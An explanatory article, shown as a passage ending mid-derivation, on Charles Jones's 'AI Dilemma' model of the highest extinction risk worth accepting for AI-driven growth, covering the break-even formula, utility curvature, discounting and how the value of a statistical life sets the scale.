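# The one-shot gamble between AI-driven growth and human extinction: how the maximum acceptable risk is calculated

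## The question, its origin and the terms it uses

The one-shot gamble is a thought experiment in the economics of artificial intelligence. A society decides once whether to adopt advanced AI. If it declines, living standards keep rising at their usual pace. If it adopts AI, either living standards rise far faster than ever before or every human being dies. Economists use the thought experiment to calculate the cutoff, which is the highest probability of extinction that the society should accept.

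Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, consumption (what people have to live on) doubles roughly every 35 years. If AI could raise the rate to 10%, consumption would double every seven years. After 40 years it would be about 55 times higher, compared with a little more than twice as high at 2%. If the same technology might also kill everyone, what probability of extinction is worth accepting for the faster growth?

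Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies economic growth, put the question in this form in a lecture on 26 May 2023 at Markus’ Academy, a Princeton series. He set out the full argument that November in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, and revised it as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) for the December 2024 issue of *American Economic Review: Insights*. According to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones began the project as back-of-the-envelope arithmetic out of curiosity, and the result surprised him.

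The growth side of the gamble rests on a standard idea in Jones's field, that living standards rise because people discover things. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet never lifted American growth above 2% for long. An AI that could do research might do so, because its owners could run a million copies at once without having to educate any of them. Even so, Jones's figure of 10% growth is deliberately generous to AI. The extinction side comes from the worry that a machine more intelligent than people, with different goals, could push them aside or destroy them.

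Jones argues that AI is most likely to be lethal in the same world where it raises living standards enormously, because both outcomes require it to be extremely capable. The gamble therefore offers growth only together with the risk of extinction. It would misdescribe the choice if engineers could build AI that was profitable but not dangerous.

The working paper contains two models. In the simpler one, society decides how many years to run the AI, and each year brings more growth and more danger. The often-quoted one-in-three chance of extinction comes from this model. In the richer model, the one-shot gamble, society decides only whether to adopt the AI, and the whole risk resolves at the moment of adoption.

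### Two forerunners

Jones had been working on a related gamble since at least 2008. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) asked how the theory of economic growth changes when new technologies can kill people as well as enrich them. According to *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the first draft dates from June 2008, and he added its simplest model, the "Russian roulette" model, in September 2009.

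*Life and Growth* (Jones, 2013) gives a fuller version of this model. Each generation is a single person who lives for one period and inherits a stock of knowledge, which determines how much there is to consume. The person decides only whether to do research. Without research, consumption stays the same and there is no danger. Research will most likely produce an idea that raises consumption by a fixed percentage, but it has a small probability of causing a disaster that kills the researcher. Death counts as zero well-being. The person therefore compares the well-being of a safe life with that of a richer life, discounted for the risk of death.

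Suppose research raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of death. Someone at today's average American living standard values life at 6 units, and 10% more consumption would raise that to 6.09. A 99% chance of 6.09 is worth 6.03, which is more than 6, so the research goes ahead. A descendant who is twice as rich values life at 6.5 units, and 10% more consumption would raise that only to about 6.55. A 99% chance of 6.55 is worth 6.48, which is less than 6.5, so the research stops. The risk is the same in both cases, but the descendant has a better life to lose and gains less from another 10%.

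Jones shows that growth ends in this way whenever extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, as it does in the common textbook case where every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit. Research can continue for ever only if extra consumption holds its value better than that. The rest of the article adds research that saves lives, such as new drugs, airbags and autopilots, and growth then never has to stop. As people get richer, they move scientists and workers towards safety, so consumption grows more slowly than it could, for example at 1% a year instead of 4%.

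The roulette model differs from the AI case in two ways. Each successful bet raises consumption by only a few per cent, and a disaster kills one generation but another follows, whereas nobody follows an extinction. As Jones notes, Leopold Aschenbrenner studied extinction in 2020 using a model in which danger rises with total consumption and falls with spending on safety. A society may then pass through a dangerous period when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for protection. Jones's contribution in 2023 was to weigh the risk against an extraordinary gain.

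The other forerunner is Scott Aaronson's blog post *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023. Aaronson, a computer scientist whose main field is quantum computing, was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. The name refers to the scholar of legend who sells his soul for knowledge. Aaronson wrote that his own Faust parameter might be as high as 0.02, or 2%.

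An early commenter under the post called this inconsistent, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the actual chance of an AI catastrophe below about 0.3, so a person who would accept only 0.02 should not want the research to continue. Other readers took the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger itself. In March, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that the first post had contained no such estimate, and then gave one: around 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction, with a similar or higher chance that it plays such a role in saving humanity. The two figures match by coincidence. A decision requires both the Faust parameter, which depends on what a person values, and the probability estimate, which depends on how the person thinks the world works.

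The cutoff in the one-shot gamble is a Faust parameter in which the prize is higher consumption instead of knowledge. Aaronson arrived at his number by introspection, while Jones calculates his from explicit assumptions about well-being, so a critic can identify which assumption is wrong. Jones does not cite Aaronson in the working paper, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

### The terms

Four ideas from general economics carry the calculation.

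Utility is well-being expressed as a number, and *expected utility* is the average utility of a risky choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a safe future is worth 10 units to someone, a successful AI future 12, and death 0. If the risk of death is 10%, the gamble on AI has an expected utility of 0.9 × 12, or 10.8, which is more than 10, so the person should take it. At a risk of 20% the expected utility is 9.6 and the person should refuse, so the cutoff lies between 10% and 20%.

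The *social planner* is an imagined decision-maker who adds up everyone's expected utility and picks the option with the highest total. No government works like this, and the concept leaves open who would really decide. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. Suppose there are 1,000 people whose lives are worth 10 units each. If 100 of them are certain to die, 9,000 units remain. If there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 die, the expected total is also 9,000, so the planner is indifferent between the two. Jones acknowledges that many people feel differently about extinction, and that a planner who shared their instinct might accept less risk.

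*Curvature*, written γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. An extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar halves if γ is 1, falls to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3. Economists also call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because a person for whom extra dollars quickly lose value will not risk much to gain more of them.

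A small change in γ makes a very large difference to the value of AI-driven growth. With today's consumption set at 1 and γ equal to 1, a case known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 units of utility, and the total has no limit. If γ is 2 instead, the first doubling adds 0.5 units, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125, so the total gain can never exceed 1 unit. This is called bounded utility. Ten doublings would make people 1,024 times as rich, which is worth 6.9 units under log utility and just under 1 unit when γ is 2.

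*Discounting* means giving less weight to well-being the later it arrives. At a rate of 2% a year, a unit of utility counts for about half as much if it comes 35 years from now, and for about 14% as much if it comes in a century. This 2% is an effective discount rate, which Jones calculates by taking pure time preference (roughly, impatience), subtracting the birth rate and adding the death rate. The planner counts everyone alive at each date, so births give later years more weight and deaths give them less. In the working paper's main case, time preference minus the birth rate is 1%, and the death rate is another 1%. The discount rate matters a lot here because extinction eliminates the whole future. Unless AI also lengthens lives, a planner who discounts less has more to lose and accepts a smaller risk.

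### What the exercise is for

Jones did not build these models to settle whether anyone should shut AI down. Jones writes that the answer depends on quantities nobody can measure precisely, and that some of the inputs are "completely made up", including the simpler model's two rates of extinction risk, 1% and 2% for each year that the AI runs. In the SIEPR article, Jones also cautions against treating the results as predictions or prescriptions.

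Invented inputs are still useful for seeing how the answer changes when one of them changes. In the simpler model with log utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but never switches it on if the risk is 2%. In the one-shot gamble, the cutoffs Jones reports range from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the curvature of utility, the discount rate, how fast consumption grows and whether AI also lengthens lives. No single figure from that range should be taken as economists' advice. But if two people accept the framework and reach very different cutoffs, they must disagree about at least one of those inputs, and they can find out which.

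Numbers are useful here, even though some of the argument could be made in words, without false precision. Few people would guess, before doing the sums, that with γ at 2 a singularity (in these models, AI that makes consumption infinite at once) justifies only slightly more risk than growth of 10% a year does. The reason is that utility has a ceiling, and it is hard to see how much this limits the acceptable risk without numbers.

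Jones notes that the set-up also leaves out ways to reduce the risk. Spending on safety might lower it, and it may be best to wait until it can fall no further before asking whether to accept what remains. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines how large the safety budget should be, which the yes-or-no gamble does not cover. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. Harm may need only one broken link, such as a hacked financial system or virology lab. The danger could therefore come well before the large gains, whereas in the one-shot gamble adoption brings both at once.

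## Writing the choice as a gamble with a break-even risk

U0 is the total welfare of a society that declines AI, and U1 is the total if it adopts AI and survives. Both totals cover all people and all future years, after discounting. Adopting AI leads to U1 with probability 1 − δ and to extinction, worth zero, with probability δ.

Declining is worth U0. Adopting has an expected worth of (1 − δ) × U1 + δ × 0, and the second term vanishes. The planner should therefore adopt AI whenever

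(1 − δ) × U1 > U0

At the cutoff, δ*, the two sides are equal:

(1 − δ*) × U1 = U0

Dividing both sides by U1 gives the lowest acceptable chance of survival:

1 − δ* = U0 / U1

The highest acceptable chance of extinction is whatever remains:

**δ* = 1 − U0 / U1**

Jones derives this formula in the richer of the working paper's two models, and every cutoff in the one-shot gamble comes from it. Assigning values to U0 and U1 is the hard part.

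Suppose that life today scores 6 a year, that life after a successful AI would score 10, and that both scores stay the same forever. The cutoff risk is then 1 − 6/10, or 40%. At that risk, the gamble offers a 60% chance of 10, which is worth 6, the same as life today.

The formula can also be written as a bet in which survival adds 4 to the score and extinction takes away 6, so the planner needs odds of at least 6 to 4 in favour of survival. High cutoffs require very large gains. If life after AI scored 20 instead of 10, the cutoff would rise from 40% to 70%. A 90% cutoff would require a score of 60, ten times today's score.

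Any unit of welfare works if it is used for both futures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses years of life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that advanced AI could hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. The cutoff is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The method is the same as in the example with 6 and 10, and Bostrom's answer differs only because he assumes a larger gain from AI.

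### What cancels

The break-even risk does not depend on population size. With N people, declining is worth N × 6 and adopting is worth (1 − δ) × N × 10, so N cancels when the two are set equal. A country of a thousand people has the same cutoff as a planet of eight billion. The people who would enjoy the gain are the same people who could die, so a larger population increases the potential gain and loss in proportion.

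This stops being true if AI changes how many people there will be. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) let AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year and got a cutoff of 52%, compared with 30% in the version that follows Jones. The additional people appear only in U1, so nothing in U0 offsets them.

In the example above, the discount rate cancels too. At a discount rate of 2%, a score that stays constant for ever is worth 50 times its yearly value (1 ÷ 0.02), so life today is worth 300 and life after AI is worth 500. At 1%, the totals are 600 and 1,000. The ratio is 0.6 each time, so the cutoff stays at 40%. The discount rate also cancels in Jones's simpler model, because all the growth arrives at once and consumption is constant afterwards. If consumption keeps growing, much of the benefit arrives late, so the discount rate affects the cutoff.

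### What does not cancel

The scores of 6 and 10 depend on where the scale starts. If we add 6 to both, life today scores 12 and life after AI scores 16. The gain is still 4, but the cutoff falls from 40% to 1 − 12/16, or 25%.

Textbook utility functions usually leave out constants like this because adding the same number to the utility of two ways of living never changes which one a person chooses. In the one-shot gamble, however, one outcome is death, and the 6 is added only to the utility of being alive, so it can change the choice.

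It helps to write the formula with a score for death, D, instead of assuming that the score is zero. The same steps then give

δ* = (U1 − U0) / (U1 − D)

With scores of 6, 10 and 0, the cutoff is 4/10. Adding 100 to all three leaves it at 4/10, because the cutoff depends only on the gaps between the scores. Setting death to zero is therefore harmless, which is why Jones calls it a "free normalization". But the formula does not determine the gap between death and life today, which was 6 in the first example and 12 in the second. Jones takes that number from evidence on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

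Two economists, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, fixed the gap in another way, and their results show how much depends on it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same break-even condition and also set death to zero. But they let a living person's utility reach zero at a subsistence level of consumption, so that someone at that level is no better off than dead. With a discount rate of 3%, AI-driven growth of 30% a year and a curvature γ of 1.5, they find a cutoff of 0.28%. With γ at 2 it is about 0.001%. (One sentence in their paper misprints the first figure as 0.0028%.)

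These figures imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which looks like a year's consumption in dollars divided by a subsistence level of one dollar. If γ is 2 and consumption today is rescaled to 1, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c and Growiec and Prettner's is 47,000 − 1/c. In both, infinite consumption would raise utility by one unit. For Jones that is one unit out of 7, which would justify a risk of about 14% if consumption otherwise stood still. For Growiec and Prettner it is one unit out of 47,000, or about 0.002%. Their function implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones's evidence suggests about 6 times.

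Valuing a year of life at 6, with the paper's other assumptions unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16% when γ is 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% when γ is 2. A planner with these preferences is still cautious, but the paper's conclusion that AI should be almost perfectly safe before anyone develops it depends more on the zero point than on people's aversion to risk.

The choice of zero point can also make extinction rank above survival. When γ is above 1, the standard utility formula is negative at every level of consumption unless a constant is added. With γ at 2, today's consumption has a utility of −1 and twice as much has −0.5, so extinction ranks above both if its utility is set to zero. The planner's condition becomes (1 − δ) × (−0.5) > −1, which holds for every δ, including certain extinction. The cutoff formula gives a meaningless −100%, because deriving it requires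 dividing by U1, which preserves the inequality only when U1 is positive.

This mistake appears in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper about the prices of AI stocks. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything except the preface and most of one appendix. The agents set the value of extinction to zero, noted that living has a negative value, and called the choice conservative. It is conservative in one narrow sense, because they were arguing that a household might rationally block AI, and treating extinction as an improvement makes that harder to show. Chen writes in the preface that the agents mishandled consumption in extinction, and that the proposition about blocking AI is incorrect as written, though it holds without extinction risk.

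harsimony's post contains a subtler case. One version of the model scores a population by its logarithm, so that additional people count for less when there are already many, and the cutoff comes out at 36%. To simplify the algebra, harsimony sets today's population to 1, on the grounds that shifting a utility scale makes no difference. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's population now scores the same as extinction. The shift would have been harmless only if extinction had moved by the same amount, and the 36% therefore depends on the unit in which harsimony happened to count people.

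### What the set-up takes for granted

Even with good estimates of U0 and U1, the formula relies on several simplifications, each of which moves the cutoff.

**The risk resolves at once.** If extinction came later, people would enjoy the benefits first, and the planner would accept more risk. With the earlier scores of 6 and 10 and a 2% discount rate, fifty years at 10 are worth about 316 and 6 a year forever is worth 300, so the planner would accept even certain extinction fifty years after adoption. In Growiec and Prettner's model with γ at 1.5, delaying the disaster by fifty years raises the tolerable probability from 0.28% to about 1.2%. The inflated value of life distorts both figures but not the direction of the change. The assumption therefore makes the cutoff too low for a single delayed disaster, but too high if the danger never ends. When Growiec and Prettner let the yearly risk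 keep rising along with consumption, the same planner accepts essentially none of it.

**The calculation assumes only two outcomes.** Humanity might also survive AI and gain little from it. If half of the futures in which people survive leave life at 6 instead of raising it to 10, the average score for survival is 8, and the cutoff falls from 40% to 25%. Leaving out disappointing futures therefore raises the cutoff.

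**The gamble assumes that declining AI is safe.** Bostrom objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette and prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a heart patient, who is in danger either way. Jones's richer model already includes ordinary deaths, through the death rate, but not extinction from other causes. If there were a 10% chance of an extinction that only AI could prevent, the safe option would be worth 5.4 instead of 6 and the cutoff would rise to 46%, so assuming that declining is safe lowers the cutoff. If AI didn't affect the other danger, that danger would reduce the value of both options by the same proportion and leave the cutoff unchanged in this example.

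**The model assumes that society cannot wait.** This raises the maximum acceptable risk, because a society that could adopt a safer AI later would have a better alternative than staying as it is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much waiting could reduce the risk. In the scenario Gan describes, a laboratory that does safety research before resuming development cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. If the 8% were a risk of extinction, waiting would be worth 0.92 × 10, or 9.2, minus whatever is lost through the delay. Few planners with that option would accept a 40% risk today.

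**Everyone gains equally.** This assumption also raises the cutoff, because the same growth adds less well-being if it goes mostly to the rich. In Chen's main example, AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, which leaves the household a quarter poorer. With log utility, its score would fall from 6 to about 5.7 and its cutoff would be about −5%. A negative cutoff means the household would turn AI down even with no risk of extinction.

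## Putting a value on being alive

The score of 6 for a year of life today comes from evidence of how people trade money against safety. People pay to make their lives slightly safer, and some take dangerous jobs for higher pay. Economists use those choices to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL), which Jones converts into years of consumption.

### What people pay for a little more safety

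The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the VSL with an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. In a group of 100,000 people, each would pay $100, on average, to cut their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. The cut would prevent one death among them on average, and together they would pay $10 million, so their VSL is $10 million. The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk, so it doesn't measure what anyone would accept in return for certain death.

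Most of the American evidence on the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike, except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year. The extra pay implies a VSL of $10 million ($1,000 divided by 1/10,000). Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers have to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of skill, region and the risk of injury.

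The other main source is surveys that ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. A survey can cover any population and any danger, but the payments are hypothetical and small probabilities confuse people. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) examined 18 surveys from low- and middle-income countries. Ten tested whether people would pay more for a bigger reduction, as they should, and only six of those found a clear difference.

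US agencies currently use a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $14 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) lists a central value of $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The method is the same for both years, and the whole increase comes from adjusting for prices and incomes.

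American agencies all rely mainly on wage studies, so their agreement does not mean that economists agree. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, relied on surveys instead and arrived at $3 million in 2005 dollars. According to Robinson and colleagues, that is about 98 times average income, while the American values are around 160 times. Using the OECD's ratio would lower Jones's 6 to a little under 4.

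The practice has also become a political dispute. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. It argued that the old method had conveyed more certainty than was justified, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). Resources for the Future responds in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) that regulators have always had to work with uncertainty, and that the VSL is still the best way to value avoided deaths. The published figures do look more certain than the evidence behind them, though the dispute doesn't provide better ones.

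### From $10 million to 6

Jones starts with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 times annual consumption, which Jones rounds to 6.

Newer data give almost the same answer, because the VSL and consumption have risen together. HHS's central VSL of $14.1 million, spread over the 40.7 years a 40-year-old American can expect to live, comes to about $346,000 a year. Jones puts consumption per person in 2023 at about $56,000, so the ratio of the two is 6.2. With HHS's low and high values, the ratio is 2.9 and 9.4.

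Dividing by all the remaining years assumes that people value a year at age 75 as much as a year at 41. HHS instead discounts future years at 3%, which reduces 40.7 years to 23.1 and raises the value of each one to $611,000, about 11 times consumption. Robinson and colleagues note that surveys find wide differences in how people weigh near and distant years, so there is no agreed correction.

A reasonable range for the score is therefore about 3 to 11. With γ at 2 and no ordinary growth, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption is 25% at a score of 3, 14% at a score of 6, and 8% at a score of 11.

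### The value of a year of life as a formula

The number 6 describes an average American today. To compare that person with someone richer or poorer, Jones needs the value of a year of life at any level of consumption:

**v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)**

Here u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, with the utility of death set to zero, and u′(c) is marginal utility, the utility added by one more unit of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the year's utility into units of consumption. Dividing by c then expresses that amount as a multiple of the person's annual consumption.

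A year of life can be worth much more than a year's spending because the first dollars a person spends are worth more than the last. Someone who lives another year benefits from all of that year's spending, including the first dollars, which buy food and shelter, while someone who pays for safety gives up only the last and least valuable dollars.

The formula also means that 1% more consumption raises a person's utility by 1/v percent. If v is 6, utility rises by a sixth of 1%. A person with a high v already gets most of what life has to offer and gains little from being richer.

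Calculating v requires a formula for utility. Jones uses a standard one, with a constant added:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ is 1

The constant ū sets the distance between living and being dead, and log is the natural logarithm. Marginal utility under this formula is c^(−γ), so the value of a year becomes:

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), when γ is not 1

v(c) = ū + log c, when γ is 1

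Consumption today is 1, so at today's level the powers of c all equal 1 and log c equals 0. Setting v to 6 then gives the constant directly:

- With γ at 1, ū = 6.
- With γ at 2, ū − 1 = 6, so ū = 7.
- With γ at 3, ū − 0.5 = 6, so ū = 6.5.

When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility. An average American therefore already has 6/7, or 86%, of the maximum utility if γ is 2, and 92% if γ is 3. Since the VSL evidence implies that utility today is close to the limit, AI can add little through consumption alone.

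### Why richer people accept less risk

The same constants show how the value of a year of life changes with consumption:

| Consumption per year | γ = 1: v = 6 + log c | γ = 2: v = 7c − 1 | γ = 3: v = 6.5c² − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 (c = 0.1) | 3.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| $20,000 (c = 0.5) | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| $40,000 (c = 1) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $80,000 (c = 2) | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| $400,000 (c = 10) | 8.3 | 69 | 649.5 |

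This rise in v explains why, in the Russian roulette model, an average person today accepts a 1% risk of death for 10% more consumption, while a descendant twice as rich refuses. For each year of life, the gain is worth about 0.1 years of consumption and the expected loss is 0.01v years of consumption, so the bet is worth taking only if v is below 10.

With γ at 2, v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's average. With log utility, consumption has to reach 55 times today's average. Either way, richer people have more to lose and benefit less from another 10% of consumption. Jones concludes that people in poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, would be more willing to gamble on AI.

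The economist Sherwin Rosen worked out much of this reasoning decades earlier in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988), which considers a person who either survives and consumes or dies. Rosen set the utility of death to zero and showed that the value of life depends on how strongly utility responds to consumption, a response equal to 1/v.

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Charles Jones include the constant. Many earlier studies of longevity left it out, which limited them to values of γ below 1. Including it let Hall and Jones use the values of γ that economists find in studies of saving, investment and work, which cluster around 2.

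Americans spent 5.2% of their resources on health in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. Hall and Jones attribute the rise to the fact that as people get richer, they gain less and less from another car or television, while another year of life keeps its value. The best share to spend on health keeps growing and passes 30% by the middle of this century if γ is 2, but slowly declines if γ is close to 1. Rising health spending is therefore evidence that v increases with income, although new medical technology and the design of health insurance may explain part of the rise.

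The same study gives a reason to doubt a VSL as high as $10 million. Hall and Jones chose $3 million, near the bottom of the range of estimates at the time. With a VSL of $5 million, optimal health spending in their model was 28% of GDP in 2000, almost double the actual share. Either Americans were spending far too little on their health or they valued their lives less than wage studies imply.

### Lives that score below zero

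The negative numbers in the table are a serious defect because they mean that a life at very low consumption is worse than death. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative when consumption c is below one-seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. The threshold is about $11,000 a year with γ at 3 and about $100 a year with log utility.

The formula gives implausible results even before that point, wherever v is below 1. As Jones notes, following Rosen, a person should always be willing to give up a year's consumption to keep living and consuming. With γ at 2, v falls below 1 at about $11,400. Someone with $8,000 a year, a fifth of the American average, has a utility of 7 − 5, or 2. Doubling that person's consumption would raise utility to 4.5. Half of 4.5 is 2.25, which is more than 2, so under the formula this person should accept a gamble with equal chances of death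 and $16,000 a year.

Evidence from poorer countries contradicts the formula at γ = 2. Indian income per person in 2015 was about a tenth of American income, after adjusting for lower prices. If consumption differed by the same ratio, the average Indian would have been below the line. Yet people at such incomes pay to avoid death. Robinson and colleagues found 26 studies from 15 countries that met their standards. They compared the plausible estimates with the American VSL and calculated how much the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The results ranged from 1.1% to 2.6% and averaged 1.5%.

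The model also predicts this number. Near the average American income, 1% more consumption raises the value of a year by about 1.2% under log utility and by 2.2% when γ is 2. HHS assumes 1%, and *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) reported that American agencies were typically assuming 0.4% to 0.6%. These figures fit log utility better than γ = 2, whereas health spending suggests the opposite. However, Robinson and colleagues dropped 12 of their 27 estimates as implausibly high or low. Their lower limit assumes that a life is worth at least the person's future consumption, which rules out a v below 1.

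Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), working at the research organisation IDinsight, surveyed 1,820 much poorer people in Ghana and Kenya, who lived on an average of $329 a year. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) put the resulting VSL at between $38,000 and $115,000, or 116 to 350 years of consumption. Spreading that over 40 years of remaining life gives a v of about 3 to 9, much the same as in the United States.

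The formula with γ at 2 predicts −0.9 for these people, and even log utility predicts only 1.2. If lower prices made their money go three times as far, log utility would predict 2.3. The answers came from hypothetical questions, and a rich person's idea of a small payment may not carry over to someone living on less than a dollar a day. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes a grant of about $300,000, most of it for piloting better ways of asking such questions. Even so, the estimated VSL of $38,000 would have to be enormously wrong for the true value to be negative.

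Several repairs are possible, and each has a cost.

Rosen's repair lets people below a certain income take the coin toss if they prefer it. The average result of their gambles follows a straight line from death, at zero, up to the point where v equals 1, so no life scores below zero. But a person on this line would pay nothing to reduce the risk of dying, which contradicts the surveys.

Raising the constant ū removes the negative scores more directly. With γ at 2, a life at $329 a year scores above zero only if ū is at least 122. At 122, a year of life would be worth 121 years of consumption to an average American, and the American VSL would be nearly $200 million. No single constant can therefore fit both countries when γ is 2.

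Lowering γ to 1 moves the line down to $100 a year, which is closest to the evidence from poor countries. But log utility has no upper limit, so a planner would accept very large risks for enough growth.

The remaining option is to apply the formula only to people like those who supplied the data. Jones's cutoffs in effect do this, since they start from average American consumption and move upward. They avoid the anomaly but don't describe a decision for the whole world.

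Suppose half of humanity lives at the American average and half at a tenth of it, with γ at 2 and no ordinary growth. The rich half scores 6 and the poor half scores −3, for an average of 1.5. If AI made consumption infinite, everyone would score 7 and the cutoff would be 1 − 1.5/7, or 79%. For the rich half alone, the cutoff is 14%. Rosen's straight line would raise the poor half's score to about 1.2 and lower the world's cutoff to 48%. A planner who counts the poor accepts more risk with or without Rosen's line, but how much more depends heavily on how the planner treats lives not covered by the American data.

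### From small risks to the death of everyone

Wage studies and surveys deal with risks of death such as 1 in 10,000, whereas the one-shot gamble may involve a 10% or 30% risk that everyone dies together.

The argument for using the VSL anyway starts from the fact that a 10% chance of extinction is a 10% chance of death for each person alive. The lecture *How to value a person's life* maintains that, by expected utility, a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing one's life is exactly 1/10,000 as bad as losing it. If that is right, we can calculate the value of a whole life from how people value small risks, and we don't need to ask them the unanswerable question of how much money they would accept for certain death.

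In a later paper, Jones values a life at $10 million and concludes that an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death from AI, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of Americans, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. At $10 million a life, removing a 0.3% risk is worth about 35% of GDP per person. The comparison is loose, since the cutbacks did not remove the risk and Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

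The main objection is that the VSL is a rate for tiny changes in risk. The EPA writes that its regulations typically change a person's yearly risk by no more than 1 in 1,000. Robinson and colleagues write that payments should be nearly proportional to risk only while the payments are small relative to income. If a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, avoiding a 50% risk at the same rate would take $5 million, which most people could not pay. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* argues that a single VSL misleads if willingness to pay varies with the size of the risk.

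This objection applies more strongly to the $100,000 calculation than to the one-shot gamble. Jones uses the VSL only to set the height of the utility curve at today's consumption, and the curve then allows for limited budgets. With γ at 2, a person facing a 1% risk of death has an expected score of 0.99 × 6, or 5.94. A life without that risk has the same score at 94.3% of today's consumption, so the person would permanently give up 5.7% of consumption to remove the risk. Multiplying the risk by 6 gives 6%. For a 10% risk, the person would give up 37.5%, while multiplication gives 60%. For a 50% risk, the person would give up 75%, while multiplication gives an impossible 300%.

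But the utility curve's shape away from today's consumption is an assumption. Small payments reveal the curve's height and slope at that level, but give little evidence of how it bends far above or below it. The same VSL is therefore compatible with both log utility and γ = 3, even though they imply very different cutoffs for acceptable risk.

The VSL also leaves out part of what people care about, because it measures only what they pay to protect themselves. The EPA notes that people are often willing to pay more when a measure also makes others safer. Someone who dies in an ordinary accident can leave money to children or friends, whereas extinction leaves no heirs. Both omissions make the VSL understate the loss from extinction, whether or not the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. If correcting for them raised v from 6 to 9, the 14% cutoff in the earlier example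 would fall to 10%.

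## Calculating the maximum acceptable risk for faster growth

The 14% cutoff for infinite consumption assumes that consumption would not grow without AI. But living standards will probably keep rising by about 2% a year even if society declines AI, so the planner has to compare slow growth with fast growth. In the main case of Jones's working paper, consumption grows for ever at 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it. The jump to 10% and the entire risk of extinction both occur on the day of adoption.

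### Adding up a growing future

Consumption today is 1. If it grows at rate g, consumption after t years is e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. When γ is above 1, utility in that year is

u = ū − e^(−(γ−1)gt) / (γ−1)

Total welfare, U, is the sum of this utility over all future years, discounted at r. The two terms are easiest to add up separately. The constant ū is the same every year, and a constant amount every year for ever is worth that amount divided by r, so it contributes ū/r. The term after the minus sign gets smaller as people get richer. Growth shrinks it by (γ−1)g a year, and discounting shrinks it by a further r. An amount that starts at 1 and shrinks at a steady rate adds up to 1 divided by that rate. The total is therefore

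**U = ū/r + [1/(1−γ)] × 1/(r + (γ−1)g)**

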